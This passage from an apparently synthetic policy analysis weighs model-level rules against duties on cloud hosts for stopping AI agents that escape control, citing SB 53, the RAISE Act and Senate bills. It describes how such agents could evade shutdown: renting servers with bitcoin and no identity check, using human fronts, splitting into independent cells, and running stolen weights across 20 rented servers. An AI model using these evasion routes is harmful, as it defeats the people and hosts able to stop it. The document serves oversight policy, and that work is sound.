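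California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a model that evades the control of its developer or user can count as such a risk only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that writes product descriptions would fall far below those thresholds.

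Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The theft of a model's parameters counts as such an incident only once it has hurt someone. If a frontier model were stolen, its developer could therefore go months without having to report the theft to the state.

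New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it applies only to large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It will require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

### What Congress is considering

The most ambitious talks took place in the Senate. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reported that developers of the most advanced models would have had a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of some unsafe models, and companies could have challenged that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also have been able to ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring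 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that nobody had published a bill text by mid-September. Two weeks later the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, has since said he hopes the parties can find common ground in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). In early December there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

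Several other proposals would affect agents that escape control. None appears to have passed either chamber.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Introduced in October 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June 2026, now being rewritten |
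| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence, defined partly by the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Let a federal judge halt a model if its escape threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage | Private draft |

The FRONTIER Act may have the best prospects because Democrats will control both chambers from January. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

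Anthropic's bill sets an unusually high bar for shutting down a model. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out, none of the recently disclosed incidents has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Commerce Department would need a court order to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. These limits would protect customers from hasty shutdowns but make the shutdown power useless against an agent doing moderate damage.

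### The Hawley-Murphy liability bill

Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would make a developer liable if the developer "knew, or had reason to know" that its agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

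The bill would fill a gap. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that existing US hacking law generally requires someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, made a similar point to senators and urged them to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

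The bill would work less well against an agent with an absent owner. Someone who forgot about an agent two years ago could argue that he wasn't knowingly running it. Hawley has described his aim more broadly, as making users liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). That would cover an owner who starts an agent and walks away, if the final text includes recklessness. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that earns its money honestly.

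Other law may already bind an absent owner. Dickinson Wright explains that American agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, and that nearly every state lets software make contracts that no human has reviewed. If an agent rents a server and accepts the terms, its owner is probably the customer. The host could therefore bill or sue the owner if it could find them.

### Five agents under both kinds of rule

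Rules on models can prevent a dangerous model from being released or stolen, while duties on providers apply later, when an agent tries to buy something.

| Agent | Which rule applies first | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys access to a company's hosted model | Model rule before release, then a provider duty on the same company | Tasks the model refuses, and the account itself | Access through a reseller, or a switch to an open-weight model |
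| Runs an open-weight model on a rented server | Model rule before release, then only a provider duty | The release itself, or later a rental with no responsible person | Models already released, fronts and out-of-reach hosts |
| Runs stolen frontier weights | Model rule on the developer's security | The theft | Copies already stolen, unless a host notices them |
| Runs on hijacked machines | Model rule, if the developer has to limit hacking | Some break-ins | Break-ins using older or modified models, because customer checks don't catch intruders |
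| Runs unattended because its owner wants it to | Provider duty | An agent whose owner stays anonymous or stops responding | Harm that occurs while the owner is still responding |

**Hosted models are the easiest to control.** A company that hosts its own model is both developer and provider, so rules on models and duties on providers both apply to it. It can train the model to refuse certain tasks, watch for suspicious use and close accounts without another company's cooperation. How well this works depends on whether the agent can get equally good access elsewhere.

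**The developer of an open-weight model can best prevent misuse before release.** At that stage it can test the model and decide not to publish it. Afterwards, anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so built-in safeguards won't stop a determined user. A rule strict enough to prevent misuse might have to block the release altogether, depriving researchers and small businesses of the model. It also couldn't prevent misuse of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

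Jurisdiction also limits rules on models. An American rule could stop US companies from publishing open-weight models, but it would have trouble stopping a Chinese developer such as MiniMax. An American host that rents out a server to run a MiniMax model still has to obey American law.

**For stolen weights, rules on developers come before duties on providers.** The developer is the only company that can prevent the theft, and SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased models. The largest models need so many machines to run that a duty on hosts could still help after a theft, although a thief backed by a government could use that government's data centers.

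**Hijacked machines are difficult for both approaches.** A developer can make a hosted model less likely to hack, and the Hawley-Murphy bill would give developers a financial reason to do so. But an agent could break in using an open-weight model. Provider duties would help mainly if the agent later tried to spend stolen money.

**An owner who wants an unattended agent is often doing nothing wrong.** Agents with owners may also appear before ownerless ones. One commenter in a 2024 discussion on the web forum LessWrong argued that an agent able to cover its costs could usually make a profit, which a human would probably want to collect. That person would keep renting servers and let the agent adapt toward whatever earned the most. Providers with a legal duty to do so can identify that owner, while most rules on models would not apply to the arrangement until the agent caused serious harm.

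### Is it easy to cut off an agent's computing power?

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that AI safety researchers were neglecting agents that copy themselves and adapt in the wild, and that they should make a nonproliferation treaty their first priority. LessWrong readers disagreed about how hard such agents would be to stop, and their discussion produced the clearest dispute over whether provider duties could work.

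One side argued that it would be hard to stop agents from earning money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power with it. It also argued that a large group of agents would be easier to detect than a small one, so growth would make the group more vulnerable.

The other side replied that huge numbers of AI chips were already untracked, and that people could buy or rent them with very few checks. An agent could recruit people to buy gaming cards in shops, or set up sham AI startups. It could place its machines in data centers that do little vetting of customers, or in ordinary offices. If it operated as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, investigators who found one wouldn't necessarily find the rest. A later commenter said they had just rented three servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, without any identity check.

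Under present conditions, the second side has the better evidence. One commenter's purchase proves little by itself, but Molty21 also rented its server with bitcoin, and no US law appears to require a host to identify an ordinary customer. The first side argued mostly about what governments could do if they tried, which is untested because no Western government has required identity checks for every rented server.

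The scale of the agents matters more than either side's main claim suggests. Suppose an agent divides itself into 100 independent cells and a serious enforcement effort has a 95% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, but on average only five survive. The person who defended the second position similarly conceded that the world could probably shut such agents out of most of the chip supply, even if it couldn't eliminate them.

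The discussion included a rough calculation for a very large model, which shows what a thief would need. Suppose the model's parameters take up 10 terabytes. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so 20 servers could hold the model, with some room to spare. Each server would handle some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. If that took about 32 kilobytes per token (a short piece of text), an ordinary data-center connection of one gigabyte a second could carry

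**1,000,000 kilobytes ÷ 32 kilobytes ≈ 31,000 tokens a second**

The commenter halved this to about 15,000 tokens per second to be realistic. The thief therefore wouldn't need a specially built supercomputer, but it would need 160 chips. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost $7,680 a day. The thief could cover that by selling tokens for about $6 per million, which is within the range that developers have charged for their strongest models, but it would need a lot of customers to keep the system running at full capacity.

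This calculation supports a duty on hosts that rent out several AI chips at a time. There are fewer such hosts than sellers of small servers, and the customer has to keep paying them. The November export rule's threshold of roughly 760 H100s would be far too high. A rule that applied from eight chips up would require an identity check for each of the 20 servers, even if the thief rented each one from a different host.

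An agent could avoid the hosts by buying its own chips, but this would take a poor agent much longer. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, cost about $1,600 at launch. The example agent saves $2 a day, so it would need 800 days to buy one, while an agent with stolen money could buy hundreds. The example agent would also need somebody to plug the card in.

The claim that crime is the harder part to stop is plausible but unproven for agents. Human criminals keep nearly all their money despite decades of bank checks. AI agents have shown many of the necessary hacking skills, but there is no well-documented case of one funding itself through crime. If agents turn out to be bad at crime as well as freelance work, lack of money will limit them more than any rule on hosts.

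### Costs, speed and mistakes

Rules on models are cheaper to administer because they apply to few companies. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $5 million of testing and audits would be 1% of that revenue. Duties on providers would cover thousands of hosts and millions of customers, most of whom have nothing to do with agents.

In the earlier detection example, 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belonged to self-sustaining agents. If one identity check costs $2, then

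**cost per agent = ($2 × 10,000,000) / 100 = $200,000**

This assumes that the check stops every agent, which it wouldn't. If half of them got through by using fronts, the cost would be $400,000 per agent stopped. Checking everyone would therefore make sense only if the average agent would otherwise do hundreds of thousands of dollars in harm. An agent that steals from smart contracts might do that much, but one that writes product descriptions wouldn't.

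A narrower duty looks much better. Checking only the 20,000 accounts that pay in crypto, which included 80 of those agents, would cost $40,000, or $500 per agent. Some agents would change their habits to avoid the check, and honest customers who pay in crypto would resent it, but the cost per agent could rise well above $500 and still be far below $200,000.

A rule on models can also do great harm if it blocks the release of a useful model. Everyone who would have used the model loses, including people no one can identify or compensate. Strict liability could also keep developers from releasing open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away can't raise prices to cover the risk of lawsuits, as a company that charges for every use can.

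Rules on models can take effect earlier than duties on providers, because a pre-release test can keep a dangerous model from the public before any agent exists. Once agents are running, providers can act faster than the deadlines in model rules require. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In that time, one copy would become about 4.5 on average if each copy started a new one every 10 days on average and nobody took any down. A host can close the account on the day it discovers the problem. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear of the incident, in which case the reporting period never starts.

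Mistakes by providers tend to be small and numerous. A shop can lose its website when its account is wrongly closed, and it is often too small to sue. Mistakes about models are rarer but affect more people at once, as when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for more than two weeks in June 2026. The worst mistake from being too permissive, releasing a dangerous open-weight model, is also the hardest to undo.

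When either kind of rule misses an agent, someone else pays for the damage. Liability is meant to shift that cost to a company that could have prevented the damage. A nonprofit and Florida's attorney general have each sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its products' conduct, according to Dickinson Wright. The firm also reports that one of the biggest AI companies now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. That clause shifts the cost from the company to its customer. It wouldn't generally stop an outside victim from suing the developer, but the victim would still have to prove a case.

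### How to draft a provider duty

A workable duty would require certain providers to verify the identity of a person behind each long-running customer, periodically ask that person to confirm they are still behind it, and suspend service if nobody responds. The details would determine which agents the duty affects.

| Drafting choice | Hosted model | Open-weight model on a rented server | Stolen weights | Hijacked machines | Unattended agent with a willing owner |
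|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover sellers of model access as well as hosts | Buyer needs a responsible person | No change | No change | Agent has to steal its model calls or run its own model | Owner may face two checks |
| Check rentals of eight or more AI chips at once, and smaller servers after two weeks | No change | Small agents can keep moving | Thief needs a front at each host | No change | Short experiments are exempt |
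| Require reasonable care, not just action on actual knowledge | Resellers must ask who their customers are | Hosts can't ignore an unclaimed server | Hosts must question large, unexplained rentals | Hosts must act on credible warnings | Hosts must follow up a missed confirmation |
| Require reports of confirmed cases | Other sellers can refuse the agent | Other hosts can look for its code or wallet | Hosts learn what to look for | Other victims get a warning | None while the owner responds |
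| Protect good-faith refusals from lawsuits | Sellers close accounts sooner | Hosts close accounts sooner | Hosts stop large rentals sooner | Hosts isolate hacked servers sooner | Owner is more likely to lose service by mistake |
| Let agents run if a person keeps confirming | Owner keeps access | A paid front can keep the agent running | No protection for the thief | No protection for the intruder | Agent can run lawfully |

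The duty should apply to businesses that rent out machines or sell model access, including resellers, because they supply what an agent uses every day and know which account is using it. Banks and exchanges already check their customers, and stablecoin issuers could be required only to freeze wallets that pay for unclaimed servers.

Exempting small hosts would lower the cost of the law, but agents could then rent from those hosts. A better exemption would depend on what the customer rents. Duties could begin at two weeks on an ordinary server, which is enough for a student project, or at eight AI chips, which is more than most hobbyists need. The law would have to count rentals by related accounts together, or a customer could avoid the limit by renting seven chips on each account. It would still miss someone who rented single chips from many unrelated hosts, though a huge model would run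 more slowly if split into such small pieces.

If a host is liable only when it actually knows that nobody controls a server, it has a reason not to ask. Under strict liability, a host would close any account that looked slightly unusual. A reasonable care standard would limit both problems. A host would meet it by asking customers to name a responsible person, verifying the answer, and following up when someone reports a problem or a confirmation fails. Hawley and Murphy's phrase "had reason to know" could work for hosts too, if the law listed the facts that count as a reason.

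Strict liability is easier to defend for developers of hosted models than for cloud hosts, because developers can test a model before release and monitor it afterwards, while a host may be unable to see what its customer is running. American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. By that standard, a precaution that costs $500 per agent would be much easier to justify than one that costs $200,000.

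Banks' experience suggests that hosts should not have to report every suspicion. They could report only servers that stayed unclaimed after suspension and agents that had caused harm. A report would identify the wallet used to pay for the server and include a technical fingerprint of the agent's program, so that other hosts could look for copies. It would not need to include customers' files.

Developers should have a matching duty to report stolen weights within a day, even if the theft hasn't led to injuries, as California's rule requires. Large hosts warned of the theft could then look more closely at new customers renting enough memory to run the stolen model. The warning could stay confidential at first, because publicizing the theft might alert the thief.

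A host that refuses or suspends an account in good faith should have a safe harbor that gives it some protection from lawsuits by the customer. US banks already have legal protection when they report suspicious activity. But blanket protection would remove one of the few deterrents to dropping an honest customer. To keep its protection, the host should have to give a reason, keep the customer's files for 30 days and restore service promptly once a responsible person appears. A host that did its checks properly should also not be liable if someone fronting for an agent deceived it.

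Owners should be able to leave an agent running for months if they remain reachable. Each could name a deputy to answer the monthly confirmation when the owner is ill or traveling, which would prevent many mistaken suspensions with little extra effort. Owners should also be able to set an end date, after which the agent would finish its work, return any remaining money and shut down.

Congress would have to reconcile the duty on providers with Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act. Agents covered by the bill would owe their users a duty of loyalty, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026). An abandoned agent has no user, but a platform that refused it access might still have to defend that decision to the FTC. The two laws would be compatible if an agent lost its right of access whenever its responsible person failed to confirm, and regained it as soon as that person confirmed.
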